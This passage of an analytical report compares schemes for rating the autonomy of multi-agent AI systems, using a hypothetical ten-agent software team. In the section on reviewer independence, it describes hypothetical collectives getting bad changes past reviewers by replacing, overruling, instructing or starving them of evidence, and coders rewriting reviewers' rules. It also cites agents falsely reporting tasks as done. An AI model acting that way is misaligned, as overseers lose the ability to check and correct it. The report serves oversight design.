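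The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where developers and other agents could read it. Feng and colleagues think this would help people choose agents that work well together. A system of only Level 1 agents is a poor choice because every agent waits for an operator to give it a task. If all the agents are Level 5, they may communicate very little, which makes the system hard to steer, debug and audit. Feng and colleagues expect better results from a mix of levels, or from many Level 2 agents collaborating. These expectations are plausible, but Feng and colleagues report no tests of them.

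The certificate does not distinguish human users from AI users. Suppose a coder earns a Level 3 certificate by consulting a human engineer, and a company then puts it to work for the planner. The coder remains at Level 3 because it still consults its user, but no human is involved in its work any more. Feng and colleagues require renewal when the agent's specifications or environment change, but it is unclear whether a new user counts as a new environment. The certificate would be more informative if it recorded what kind of user the agent had during testing.

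Zheng and colleagues' permission grade avoids this problem because it depends on people. They hold that an agent should not operate at a level above the accountability its human organisation will accept. Replacing the engineer with a planner doesn't make the company more willing to answer for the coder's mistakes, so it gives the company no reason to raise the permitted level.

### Reviewers that are not users

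The graph of the ten agents has no arrow from a reviewer to a coder. The planner asked the coders to do the work, so the planner is their user. The reviewers did not ask for it, so under Feng and colleagues' definition their approvals and 80 rejections a day do not affect the coders' ratings. Every coder would stay at Level 3 even if the company removed both reviewers.

This is an odd result for an approach whose main attraction is that it recognises supervision by AI. The approach can even exclude human supervision. If the planner had asked the release agent to do its job, the human who decides the 5 escalated cases would not be the release agent's user, and those decisions would not count towards the agent's rating.

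The rating also depends on the route messages take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code for a common design in which an AI supervisor decides whether to call a researcher, a coder or a reviewer next, and each reports back to the supervisor. If the reviewer finds a fault, the supervisor can ask the coder to fix it, which counts as user involvement because the supervisor is the coder's user. The same complaint does not count when the reviewer sends it straight to the coder, as in the ten-agent collective.

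A coder might also request its own review, as OpenAI's coding agents do. The coder would then be the reviewer's user, and the arrow in the graph would run from the coder to the reviewer. Anyone reading the graph would take the reviewer for the coder's assistant, even if the coder could release nothing without the reviewer's approval.

*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system for developing economic theory in which some agents act as gates. They read the files that other agents leave in a shared workspace and give verdicts on them. They can also recommend sending the work back to an earlier stage, which a human must confirm. Otherwise, a central program fixes the order in which the agents run. The gates exist to judge other agents' work, but they request nothing from those agents and so are not their users.

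The obvious fix is to count anyone who directs, approves or corrects an agent, whoever made the original request. This is closer to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's principal. Similarly, at level A2 of the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may take a consequential action only after "required human approval or equivalent external confirmation". A reviewer agent's confirmation would count if it were equivalent to a person's. The coders would then be at A2, while the planner, which assigns work to subordinates, could be at the top level, A4.

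After this repair, an agent can have several supervisors and a different level for each. A coder might be at Level 3 relative to the planner, which it consults, and at Level 4 relative to a reviewer, which only approves its changes. This makes the graph more accurate but harder to read.

Some reviewers, though, arguably should not be drawn as supervisors. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), an agreement among agents of equal standing is only a proposal until a separate authority approves it under a signed policy, because peers can agree on something the policy forbids and one of them may be compromised. A reviewer in such a system gives advice, so drawing it as a supervisor would be misleading. The reviewers in the ten-agent collective can block a change, so they should be drawn as supervisors.

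### Two pairs with the same ratings

The members' ratings do not determine how autonomous the group is, even when every arrow showing who supervises whom is included. Two pairs of agents are enough to prove this.

In the first pair, agent A works with a human engineer on a billing program. They plan together, and the engineer can edit A's work or take it over. A asks agent B to help with the tests and works with B in the same way. A is at Level 2 relative to the engineer, and B is at Level 2 relative to A.

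In the second pair, agents C and D look after a payment page. Whichever agent receives an automatic alert asks the other for help. They share plans, edit each other's work and take over from each other. Each is at Level 2 relative to the other. Somebody built them and can presumably switch them off, but no human takes part in their work.

All four agents are at Level 2. But a person shapes the first pair's work from day to day, so an assessor who counted only human oversight would rate that pair at about Level 2 and the other at Level 5. No formula that uses only the members' levels can distinguish the pairs, because those levels are the same in both.

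Supporters of this approach can reply that they claim only to rate individual agents, and that all four of these ratings are correct. That is a fair answer to an engineer who has the whole graph, but it is less helpful to a customer who hears that every agent in a product has a Level 2 certificate and concludes that people work closely with the product. The many collaborating Level 2 agents that Feng and colleagues recommend could be arranged like either pair.

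### Chains and cycles

In the first pair's graph, the arrows form a chain from the engineer to A and from A to B, so following them backwards from B leads to the engineer. In the second pair's graph, the arrows form a cycle, so following them backwards from C leads to D and then back to C, without reaching anyone else.

Having a human at the top of a chain doesn't guarantee much human control further down. If the engineer works closely with A but A lets B run unattended, nobody checks B's work. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a chain in which A delegates to B, and B passes part of the job to C. A may be unable to watch C directly, so they propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A is then monitoring B's ability to monitor C. They also warn that in long chains each agent may carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding near the top spreads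 all the way down.

In a chain of agents, an assessor can at least find the first user and ask what that user does, but a cycle has no first user. If three agents approve one another's work in a ring, every action has an approver and every approver has a supervisor, but no one outside the ring has looked at the work.

Cycles can also form by accident. Suppose the software that the ten agents maintain includes the reviewers' own instructions. The coders can then alter the reviewers who approve their changes. A coder might propose making the reviewers less strict, and the reviewers might agree. The developer could break the cycle by requiring a human to approve any change to those instructions.

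One formal result suggests that a group's shape matters for accountability too. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) models groups of humans and AI agents as graphs whose arrows show who influences whom. Tibebu and Shemtaga ask when responsibility for an outcome can be divided among the members. In their model, only members who helped cause the outcome can bear responsibility, nobody can bear more than they could foresee, at least one member must bear a significant share, and the shares must add up to 100%.

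Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that fully dividing responsibility among the members of a group can become impossible when humans and AI agents influence one another in a cycle. Each AI agent in the cycle gets a score between 0 and 1, which multiplies how far it acts outside human approval by how independent its beliefs are of its human supervisor's. If the lowest score is 0.7, no member can foresee more than 30% of certain outcomes of the cycle, so no member can bear more than 30% of the responsibility for them. Three members can then bear at most 90% between them, which leaves 10% that nobody bears. In general, the division is impossible when the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such cycle. Because this limit depends on the size of the cycle, two groups whose agents have identical autonomy scores can fall on opposite sides of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga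 checked the result on 3,000 artificial graphs, which tests the model's consistency but not whether it describes real organisations.

The theorem covers only cycles that include a human, so it doesn't apply to C and D. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, two AI agents, one recommending treatments and one allocating resources, influence each other in a cycle of their own. The calculation omits the allocator because it shares no cycle with a physician, even though it acts without human approval far more than the other agents do.

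A company could assign every agent a human owner, but a chain of ownership can end at a person even when the chain of supervision doesn't. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to an accountable human, who grants it limited powers for a limited time. Under this scheme, C and D would each have a named owner. But if Alice, for instance, lets her agent trade up to $50,000 until a set hour, she can be accountable for its trades without looking at any of them.

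### Testing an agent with a helper

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, human or AI, stands by to help. They consider inspecting the agent's code a useful start, but think it misses how the agent and its user interact.

The assessor chooses a pass rate that counts as success. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches that pass rate, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, the user acts as a Level 4 approver, accepting or rejecting what the agent proposes. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, as at Level 3, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one with the least help it needs to reach the pass rate. An agent could need five rounds to qualify for Level 1, so an assessor may save time by starting at the level that seems most likely.

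Suppose an assessor gives one of the coders 100 tasks and sets the threshold at 80%. The coder completes 60 alone. An AI reviewer then rejects the 40 failures, and the coder gets 30 of them right on another attempt, for a total of 90. The coder needed an approver, so it is at Level 4. The assessor then tests the coder and the reviewer together as one system. They complete the same 90 tasks without outside help, which puts them at Level 5.

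| What the assessor tests | Passes without outside help | Passes with an outside approver | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 60% | 90%, with the AI reviewer | 4 |
| Coder and reviewer together | 90% | Not needed | 5 |

Both ratings follow the procedure correctly. A developer can learn from the first that the coder shouldn't work without a reviewer, and a company can learn from the second that the two agents can do the job without its staff. Someone who saw only "Level 4" might well assume that a person was signing off the work.

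The two ratings differ only because the threshold lies between 60% and 90%. If the threshold were 50%, the coder would pass alone, and both the coder and the pair would be at Level 5. If it were 95%, the coder would need more than an approver, and the pair would also need outside help. If a third agent provided that help as an approver, the pair would be at Level 4 and the three agents together at Level 5. When the helper is an AI system, an assessor can raise any Level 4 rating to Level 5 by counting the helper as part of the system.

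The test also measures what an agent needs, which may differ from what its company allows. A better coder that completed 85 tasks alone would be at Level 5, even if the company still required a reviewer to approve every change. This fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' argument that a developer can choose a low level for a very capable agent. Their test would detect that choice only if the agent itself stopped to wait for its user and so failed the tasks it attempted alone. A certificate based on the test would therefore have to name the agents tested together, the user that stood by, and any approvals the company requires in actual use.

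## The case for counting AI review as oversight

Rejecting a faulty change keeps the fault out of the software, whether an engineer or a reviewer agent rejects it. On the functional view, overseeing an agent means noticing its errors, stopping them and getting them corrected. Any reviewer that does this reliably therefore lowers the autonomy of the agents it reviews, which lowers the collective's single rating.

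### Oversight as a set of tasks

Descriptions of human oversight often list an overseer's tasks and qualifications. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes monitoring a system, detecting malfunctions, flagging inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, overwriting them, taking over manually, and stopping the system. It assigns these tasks to people, but the qualification it requires is skill. Supporters of the functional view ask why review by an AI system with the same skill shouldn't count as oversight.

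Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, come fairly close to the functional view without adopting it. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and who can intervene when necessary to reduce the risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on everything without exercising judgement does not qualify. On their account, being human is necessary but not sufficient. The functional view does not require the overseer to be human, but still requires the ability to find and stop errors.

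On the functional view, the reviewers fill the role of approver, so the ten agents without escalation are at Level 4 and the unreviewed swarm is at Level 5. The human-only approach awkwardly puts both at Level 5.

The reviewers must catch faults reliably, because a reviewer that approves everything provides no oversight, even though the log shows a review. An assessor would have to measure how many faults the reviewers catch and decide how many are enough. If the coders produce 100 faulty changes a day and the reviewers stop 80, 20 reach customers. That might be tolerable for software that displays the canteen menu but not for software that runs the payroll.

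The dispute with the human-only approach is largely about what oversight is for. If its only purpose is to catch errors, an AI reviewer is as good as an equally accurate person. But people may also want oversight to keep them in control of what the system does and to make somebody answerable when it fails. A reviewer agent could catch every error without doing either.

### Support from the Singapore Consensus

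*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research priorities, accepts a role for AI in oversight. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include the best-known experts to have accepted such a role. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists human oversight as the last of its ten principles.

That principle addresses the problem that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex chains of them. Under it, people make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The accepted methods are approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Companies can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

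The companion report also says that when agents delegate to other agents, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents' work, should maintain coherent oversight across the whole chain. For the ten agents, that operator is the company that runs them, not the planner that assigns their tasks. The company would need to know which changes the reviewers examine, what they check for, and what happens to changes they reject.

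This only partly supports the functional view. The companion report treats AI assistance as one form of human oversight but still calls for human decisions. The main report, however, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight. It also describes the unverified alignment of the overseeing systems as a core research gap. An assessor could cite *Singapore Consensus 2026* to support counting AI review alongside human decisions, but not in place of them.

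A blog post, *Human-Out-of-the-Loop Is a Spectrum, Not a Switch*, goes further and makes AI review a separate level of autonomy. Its five-level scale runs from humans doing the work with an agent's help to agents acting without any review. At the fourth level, agents act, other agents review them, and humans see only the escalated cases. The studio behind the post, which describes itself as staffed entirely by AI agents, runs most of its work this way but requires human approval for anything that involves money, legal commitments or a person's credentials.

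The original ten agents, with five escalations a day, fit the studio's agent-review setting, and the swarm fits the unreviewed one. The scale therefore distinguishes careful groups from careless ones, as supporters of the functional view want. But this evidence is one team's account of its own practice, with no figures on how many errors its reviewers catch, so it is weak.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

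People use the term "AI oversight" for arrangements that leave humans with very different amounts of control. An AI system may help a human decide, make decisions under rules that a human wrote and can revoke, or make decisions under rules that the AI collective can change.

Suppose a reviewer agent reads all 1,000 of the day's changes and flags 30, and an engineer decides on those 30. The engineer clearly oversees the flagged changes, so human reach is 3%. The engineer less clearly oversees the other 970, because the agent chose which changes the engineer would look at. The case for counting those 970 as overseen is stronger if the engineer can open and stop any change and sometimes checks unflagged ones.

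Even the engineer's decisions on the 30 may not be fully independent. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can change its alarm thresholds and override its priorities. After long use, though, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. Baum and Laux think effective oversight requires the ability to assess the system at least partly independently, and this kind of dependence gradually weakens that ability.

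The engineer could instead write rules and leave the reviewers to apply them. The reviewers might have to reject any change to the payroll that lacks a test and escalate any change that deletes customer records. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can oversee an agent this way. Before the agent acts, a person sets out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a case over. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

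Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. This pattern is easy to miss when approving refusals one by one, but someone who read the whole week's record could notice it and add a rule to protect time for students.

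On this account, the engineer who writes the reviewers' rules oversees the collective, but only while inspection and revision continue. The engineer must be able to read the records, so a million justifications in a form no human can read would not be enough. Revisions must also reach the agents reliably and soon enough to matter. Baum and Laux add that a choice nobody can revisit during the system's life is a design decision, not a form of oversight. Human reach doesn't rise under this arrangement, because the engineer decides what kinds of change are acceptable but doesn't rule on individual changes.

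The rules also need interpreting. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and language models to judge ambiguous ones. In their example, an email agent needs a person's approval once it has generated an email, and a language model reads the activity log to decide whether it has. That judgement is easy, but a rule against "risky" changes would leave far more to the model and give the engineer who wrote the rule less control over the outcome.

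Cheng and colleagues also treat the move from human review to written policies as an increase in autonomy. In "supervised autonomy", agents carry out limited tasks under human review. In "governed autonomy", their highest stage, agents act more independently within policy limits. This ordering is closer to the human-only approach than to the functional view.

The engineer's position is much weaker if the agents can rewrite the rules, for example because the coders maintain the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers might still reject 80 changes a day, so a count of the errors they catch would show no difference. But the agents could remove a rule within days of the engineer adding it. The engineer can still set the goal, read reports and use the off-switch, but no longer oversees the review unless each new rule needs the engineer's consent.

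Supporters of the functional view could lower the rating in all of these cases, provided the reviewers catch enough errors. They have the least reason to expect reviewers to keep doing so when the agents under review can change the standard their work has to meet.

### When a reviewer stands outside

The main objection to the functional view is that a reviewer inside the collective is not an outside check, however many errors it catches. According to the self-control argument, when the reviewer vetoes an action, the collective is only reconsidering its own decision.

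Baum and Laux's account of human oversight supports this objection. They distinguish between a gate, a person the process needs in order to produce a decision, and a switch, a person who can step in but isn't needed. In their account, the overseer is the person who acts as a switch. If every change needs a reviewer's approval, the reviewer is a gate, so by the same reasoning it is part of the process.

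Taken strictly, this argument would also rule out counting human approvers as overseers, because a human who must sign off on every change is also a gate. Baum and Laux allow one person to be both a gate and an overseer, but they warn that someone who has to keep a process running may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. One of their remedies is to add a structurally independent overseer at another level of the organisation. This suggests that the reviewer's degree of independence matters, rather than whether the process needs its approval.

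An assessor can judge a reviewer's independence by testing each way the collective could get a bad change past it. The agents could replace it with a more lenient reviewer, release the change without its approval, instruct it to approve, or show it only favourable evidence.

- **Who appoints the reviewer and can replace it?** If the planner can swap a strict reviewer for a lenient one, the collective has chosen its own judge.
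- **Can the collective overrule it?** If the release agent can put a rejected change into service, the reviewer only gives advice. The AI-run studio's rule is a good model here, since even the agent in charge of the company cannot override a missing approval.
- **Whose instructions does it follow?** A reviewer that takes orders from the planner may approve a change because the planner says it is urgent. Tomašev and colleagues compare such relations to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large gap in rank can keep junior staff from voicing concerns. They suggest that an agent's tendencies to flatter and to follow instructions could have a similar effect.
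- **Does it see evidence that the worker did not select?** A coder that writes both a change and the tests for it can leave out the test that would fail. Baum and colleagues point to *Agents of Chaos*, in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. A reviewer that read only the reports would have approved that work.

These tests measure independence and not accuracy. A reviewer could pass all of them and still miss most faults, for instance if it runs on the same model as the coders and makes the same mistakes.

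These questions do make the functional view harder to manipulate. Moving the two reviewers into a separate product wouldn't change any of the answers, because the same people would still appoint them and the same agents would still supply their evidence.

### The same reviewers under different management

Suppose the company is now a client that pays an outside operator to run the ten agents. Nobody escalates anything, and each of the day's 1,000 actions needs a reviewer's approval. The reviewers could belong to the operator, the client or an independent auditor.

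| Test | Run by the operator | Run by the client | Run by an independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the reviewers? | The operator | The client | The auditor, though whoever pays can end the contract |
| Can the other agents overrule them? | Only if the operator's settings allow it | No, if the client's systems refuse unapproved changes | No, if the contract lets the auditor block releases |
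| Whose instructions do they follow? | The operator's and the planner's | The client's | The auditor's |
| What evidence do they see? | Mainly what the coders submit | Whatever the client's own systems hold, and the results of its own tests | Whatever the contract lets the auditor obtain |

With the operator in charge, the reviewers fail at least two tests, because they take instructions from the planner and depend on the coders for evidence. The operator could fix both problems by locking the reviewers' instructions and giving them their own copy of the software to test. The reviewers would then be a real check on the other eight agents, but still not much of a check on the operator, which sets the coders' goals and the reviewers' standards. If the operator has misunderstood what the client wants, both groups will probably share that misunderstanding.

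The client's reviewers have the strongest claim to count as outside the collective, because the client chooses them, tells them what to look for, and controls the systems that a change has to enter. The collective being rated is then the planner, the six coders and the release agent. On the functional view, these eight agents have an outside approver and belong at Level 4 if that approver is accurate enough. An assessor who counts only human oversight would leave them at Level 5 unless people at the client made some of the decisions.

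An auditor may provide a weaker check than the client even if it is further from the operator. Suppose the auditor reports every three months on a sample of changes that the operator selects. The auditor follows its own standards, but the operator controls its evidence, and the report arrives after customers have used the software. The audit would lower the rating only if the auditor could choose its own sample and stop a release. If the operator also pays the auditor and can drop it after a bad report, the auditor also does poorly on the appointment test.

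Under the Singapore principle, an operator that hires an auditor still has its own duties. It still runs the orchestration layer, so it has to maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain.

### Who answers for what a reviewer approves

A second objection to the functional view concerns accountability. A reviewer agent can't pay damages, lose a professional licence or explain itself to a court as an engineer can. Critics can argue that if it approves a change that deletes the payroll data, nobody took responsibility for the approval, so the approval was not oversight.

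Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as including a transfer of accountability as well as authority, even to an AI. But it isn't obvious what it would mean to hold a reviewer agent accountable when its operator can quickly replace it.

A better reply is that accountability can stay with the people who put the reviewer to work instead of passing to the reviewer. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. Someone is answerable for a harm if others are entitled to demand reasons from them. An answerable person is not necessarily to blame, since they may be able to show that they did nothing wrong, or that they did but could not reasonably have known better.

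The answerability is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they could not have foreseen, since they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The engineer never saw the change that wiped the payroll, but decided what the reviewers should check and how often to inspect their work, and can therefore owe the payroll staff an explanation.

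Several parties can be answerable at the same time. If the operator's software failed to apply the engineer's rules, the operator is fully answerable too, and the engineer is no less answerable as a result. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that more for one party leaves less for the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem relies on that idea. Without it, there is no leftover share of responsibility that nobody bears, although it may still be hard to decide who should answer first.

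To give a useful answer, the engineer must be able to find out what happened. Cheng and colleagues propose decision journals that record the inputs, the policies in force, the agent's reasoning, its action and any human intervention. The entries for inputs and actions are probably the most useful. *Singapore Consensus 2026* warns that a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, so an AI reviewer's recorded reason for approving a change may not be the real one.

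The reply works best when a person wrote the reviewers' rules and can change them. If the agents have rewritten those rules, the person can no longer defend the standard the reviewers applied, but still has to explain why they let the collective run that way. Baum and colleagues hold that people should put off deploying a system they cannot genuinely oversee.

Strict answerability doesn't settle who should compensate the payroll staff. Baum and colleagues also limit their argument to a single person supervising one or more agents. They leave out systems whose agents negotiate jointly and cases where an institution is in charge. Applying their reply to a company with ten agents that review one another therefore goes beyond what they defend.

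## The case for a profile instead of a single level

Three of the approaches produce levels: counting only human decisions, rating each agent against its supervisor, and counting AI review as oversight. A level leaves out anything its definition doesn't cover. The fourth approach instead reports a profile of separate scores. A careful collective and a careless one could then have the same score for human involvement but different scores for internal review, and nobody would have to decide which score measures autonomy.

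The idea of using a profile is older than language models. Researchers who studied pilots, robots and work teams had already found that a single scale gave different systems the same level.

### Functions and conditions

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own grade, from fully manual to fully automatic.

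A profile can distinguish between two companies that might both get a middling level on a single scale. Both use agents to maintain software. In the first, agents find and diagnose faults and write repairs, but an engineer chooses which repairs to release. In the second, an engineer finds and diagnoses the faults, and agents choose and release the repairs. The first engineer needs time to weigh each repair, while the second needs good tools for spotting faults and a way to withdraw a bad release.

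The ten agents would be close to fully automatic on all four functions, apart from the 5 decisions a day that the human makes. Adding internal reviewers would not change the four grades, because a reviewer also acquires information, analyses it and selects an action automatically. The grades also may not predict well what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

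US government agencies and their contractors took a different approach for unmanned vehicles. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe the scheme that came out of 17 workshops. It scores a robot on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. The term "autonomy level" applies only to independence from humans, and the other two scores give the context for it.

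Their example is a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but hardly deserves a high autonomy rating for that. Feng and colleagues would accept a top level for a calculator that runs all day unattended, even though its task is just as simple. With three axes, an assessor can report both that nobody supervises the machine and that its task is very simple.

Workshop participants considered merging the scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence into one index, but generally thought the result would be over-simplified. Huang and colleagues give example scores for three robots, in that order. The first scores 5, 5 and 5. The second, which does simple jobs with little help, scores 2, 5 and 8. The third, which does difficult jobs in easy surroundings with somewhat more help, scores 7, 2 and 6. All three total 15, and Huang and colleagues leave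 open whether that total is useful.

Averaging can also conceal a weakness that makes the other scores irrelevant. If a robot perceives its surroundings poorly, sophisticated tactics won't help it much, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of those two scores instead of their average. Similarly, if the coders in a collective can rewrite the reviewers' instructions, the fact that reviewers examine every change shouldn't compensate for that weakness.

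In this scheme, collaboration counts towards mission complexity, and missions for a "team of teams" are at the top of that axis. The ten agents' cooperation would therefore raise their complexity score without changing their human-independence score.

### Scores for groups of agents

Händler's *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures* applied the idea in 2023 to groups of agents that run on language models. He examined 12 aspects of each system's design, including how it breaks a goal into tasks, how its agents communicate and who defines their roles. He argues that giving the whole system a single grade would oversimplify it.

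Every aspect gets two scores from 0 to 2. The autonomy score is 0 if the agents follow rules that the designers fixed, 1 if they can adapt within a framework, and 2 if they organise themselves. The other score is for what Händler calls alignment, meaning how far users can adjust the system. It is 0 if they can't, 1 if they can set preferences before the system starts, and 2 if they can also steer it while it runs.

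He scored seven open-source systems. SuperAGI and AgentGPT had the same autonomy scores on all 12 aspects, but users could adjust six aspects of SuperAGI and only three of AgentGPT. An autonomy rating alone would not have shown this difference. None of the seven scored 2 for alignment on any aspect. These are early systems, so the scores are poor evidence about current products, but the method still works.

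MetaGPT, whose agents take roles in a simulated software project, is the closest of the seven to the ten software agents. It scores 2 for breaking down goals and for carrying out tasks, but 0 for orchestration, because its designers fixed the order of the stages. Händler measures independence from rules that humans wrote in advance, not independence from humans during the work. A compulsory review step could therefore lower a system's autonomy score even if no person takes part in the review, much as it could under Cihon and colleagues' scheme.

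*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), an essay for software engineers, uses only two axes. Agency is how far one agent goes before it comes back to a person. Orchestration is how many agents run and who coordinates them. One agent that works towards a goal by itself is high on agency and low on orchestration. Five agents that each edit a separate copy of the code and wait for a person to approve every step would be low on agency but in the middle on orchestration. Osmani thinks a single ladder can't place both cases because it treats trusting one agent and coordinating many as the same thing. The ten software agents are high on both axes.

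Osmani also keeps a six-level ladder to describe how engineers tend to progress, and its Level 1, "supervised action", illustrates the trouble with single levels. At this level, an agent asks before doing anything consequential. People get tired of approving things, so Osmani points to a feature of OpenAI's Codex that hands some of these approvals to a separate reviewer agent. He describes this under Level 1, even though no person sees the approvals that the reviewer gives. His two axes don't record the difference either, because they cover how far agents go and how many there are, but not who checks them.

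The number of agents in a group is a poor guide to what the group can do. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz simulated swarms of 50, 100 and 200 simple robots looking for a goal. In open space, a larger share of the robots reached the goal in larger swarms, because robots that found it passed its location to their neighbours. When they added one obstacle for every five robots, the result reversed. About 20% of the robots reached the goal in a swarm of 50, but only a small percentage did in a swarm of 200, because the obstacles had broken the swarm into groups that couldn't pass the location on.

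Goodrich and colleagues also give a formal reason to doubt that every system has a place on one ladder. They start from the set of all courses of events that a robot's algorithm can produce within a time limit, which they call its behavior potential (*BP*). The courses that reach the goal form its success potential (*SP*). They then measure two things separately:

- fulfillment, |*SP*| / |*BP*|, which is the proportion of possible courses that succeed and so indicates how little help the robot needs;
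- level of autonomy, which is higher for robot 1 than for robot 2 if and only if *SP*₁ ⊃ *SP*₂, meaning that robot 1 can succeed in every way robot 2 can and in at least one more.

A thermostat that only has to keep a room below a set temperature can have perfect fulfillment, although it can do very little. Under the second definition, some robots can't be ranked against each other. Goodrich and colleagues ran three sets of instructions through 50 trials on a grid with narrow passages. The weakest set reached the goal only twice, but in one of those trials both of the others failed. The strongest therefore doesn't have a higher level than the weakest, despite succeeding far more often. Two software collectives could be in the same position if one can repair databases but not web pages and the other can do the reverse.

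In this scheme, help from another agent raises a robot's level because the robot can reach goals it couldn't reach before. A reviewer that helps a coder succeed would therefore make the coder more autonomous, although on the functional view it makes the coder less autonomous. Both ratings can be right if the first measures what the coder can achieve and the second measures who controls it, which is a good reason to keep two scores.

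### Hackman's authority matrix

None of these schemes was designed for a group that manages itself while somebody outside keeps part of the authority. Organisational psychologists have studied such groups for decades, because many companies use them. The Harvard psychologist J. Richard Hackman sorted teams into a matrix by which kinds of authority they hold. O'Reilly's *Types of Teams in Organizations*, an extract from a management textbook, traces the matrix to Hackman's 1987 chapter "The Design of Work Teams". Mountain Goat Software's *Two Types of Authority Leaders Must Give to Self-Organizing Teams* describes what each type of team adds.

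| Type of team | Does the work | Monitors and manages how the work is done | Decides who is on the team | Sets the team's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager-led | Team | Managers | Managers | Managers |
| Self-managing | Team | Team | Managers | Managers |
| Self-designing | Team | Team | Team | Managers |
| Self-governing | Team | Team | Team | Team |

Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, gives a professional string quartet and a small family grocery as examples of self-governing teams.

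The ten agents are a self-managing team because they divide up the work, do it and check it, but the company chose them and a human sets the goal. In the matrix, their internal review counts as authority over monitoring that the team holds and managers do not, so it does not make the team manager-led. If the planner could add coders or remove a reviewer, the team would be self-designing.

Hackman thought that deciding which kinds of authority to give a team was as important as deciding how much. Based on his research, he advised managers to insist on the ends a team pursues and leave the means to the team. Managers who dictate every procedure lose many of the advantages of having a team, and those who hand over everything may find the team pursuing ends they never wanted.

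Hackman's advice is harder to apply to review rules. These rules are means, so a manager who followed him would leave them to the team. But he was writing about what makes human teams effective, and a company that runs AI agents also has to know that the agents' checks still work. It could let the agents decide how to fix a fault but not what counts as an adequate review.

The matrix has two limitations when applied to agents. It records who holds authority, not whether they use it, so a swarm of coders that is free to arrange reviews but never does would also be self-managing. Its types are also cumulative, each adding to the last, but software permissions needn't follow that order. A company could let its agents recruit new coders but forbid them to change the reviewers, making the collective self-designing in only one respect.

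### A profile for the ten agents

The following profile is our own illustration. It borrows from the schemes above, but no standards body has adopted it and nobody has tested it. It has five parts:

- Human reach appears twice, once by count and once weighted by stakes.
- Power and time to stop covers what a human can halt, how soon they would know that they should, and whether anyone could still undo the damage.
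- Coverage of internal review is the share of consequential actions that another member examines before they take effect.
- Reviewer independence is how far a reviewer's errors, information and incentives differ from those of the agent it reviews.
- Authority over goals, membership and review rules records, for each of these three things, whether humans or agents can change it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also profile systems such as AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars, but they give autonomy a single level alongside three other dimensions of agency. The profile in this report divides autonomy itself into separate parts.

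Time matters in the second part because people won't press an off-switch until they learn that something is wrong. Osmani suggests asking how quickly people would know that they were wrong about what a system is doing, and how cleanly they could undo it. If a human can stop the ten agents in a second but reads on Friday about a faulty change that went live on Monday, customers have had the faulty version for four days.

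Coverage and independence do not show how many faults the reviewers catch. An assessor who has measured that should report it too.

Human reach needs a formula. The assessor lists the collective's consequential actions and gives each action *i* a weight *wᵢ* for what is at stake. The value of *hᵢ* is 1 if a human decided the action and 0 if not. Then:

human reach = Σ(*wᵢhᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*

The formula divides the total weight of the actions that humans decided by the total weight of all the actions. A commentary in eVTOL News, an aviation trade publication, argues that autonomy has no degrees for any given task, because a system either performs the task autonomously or has supervision. The formula is compatible with that view, because each action is marked as either decided by humans or not, and the assessor gets a percentage only by adding up the whole day.

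If every action has a weight of 1, human reach for the ten agents is 0.5%. But the escalated actions may matter much more than the rest. If each of the 5 escalated actions has a weight of 100 and each of the other 995 has a weight of 1, human reach is 500 / 1,495, or 33%.

| Weight of each escalated action | Total weight decided by the human | Total weight of all actions | Human reach |
|---|---|---|---|
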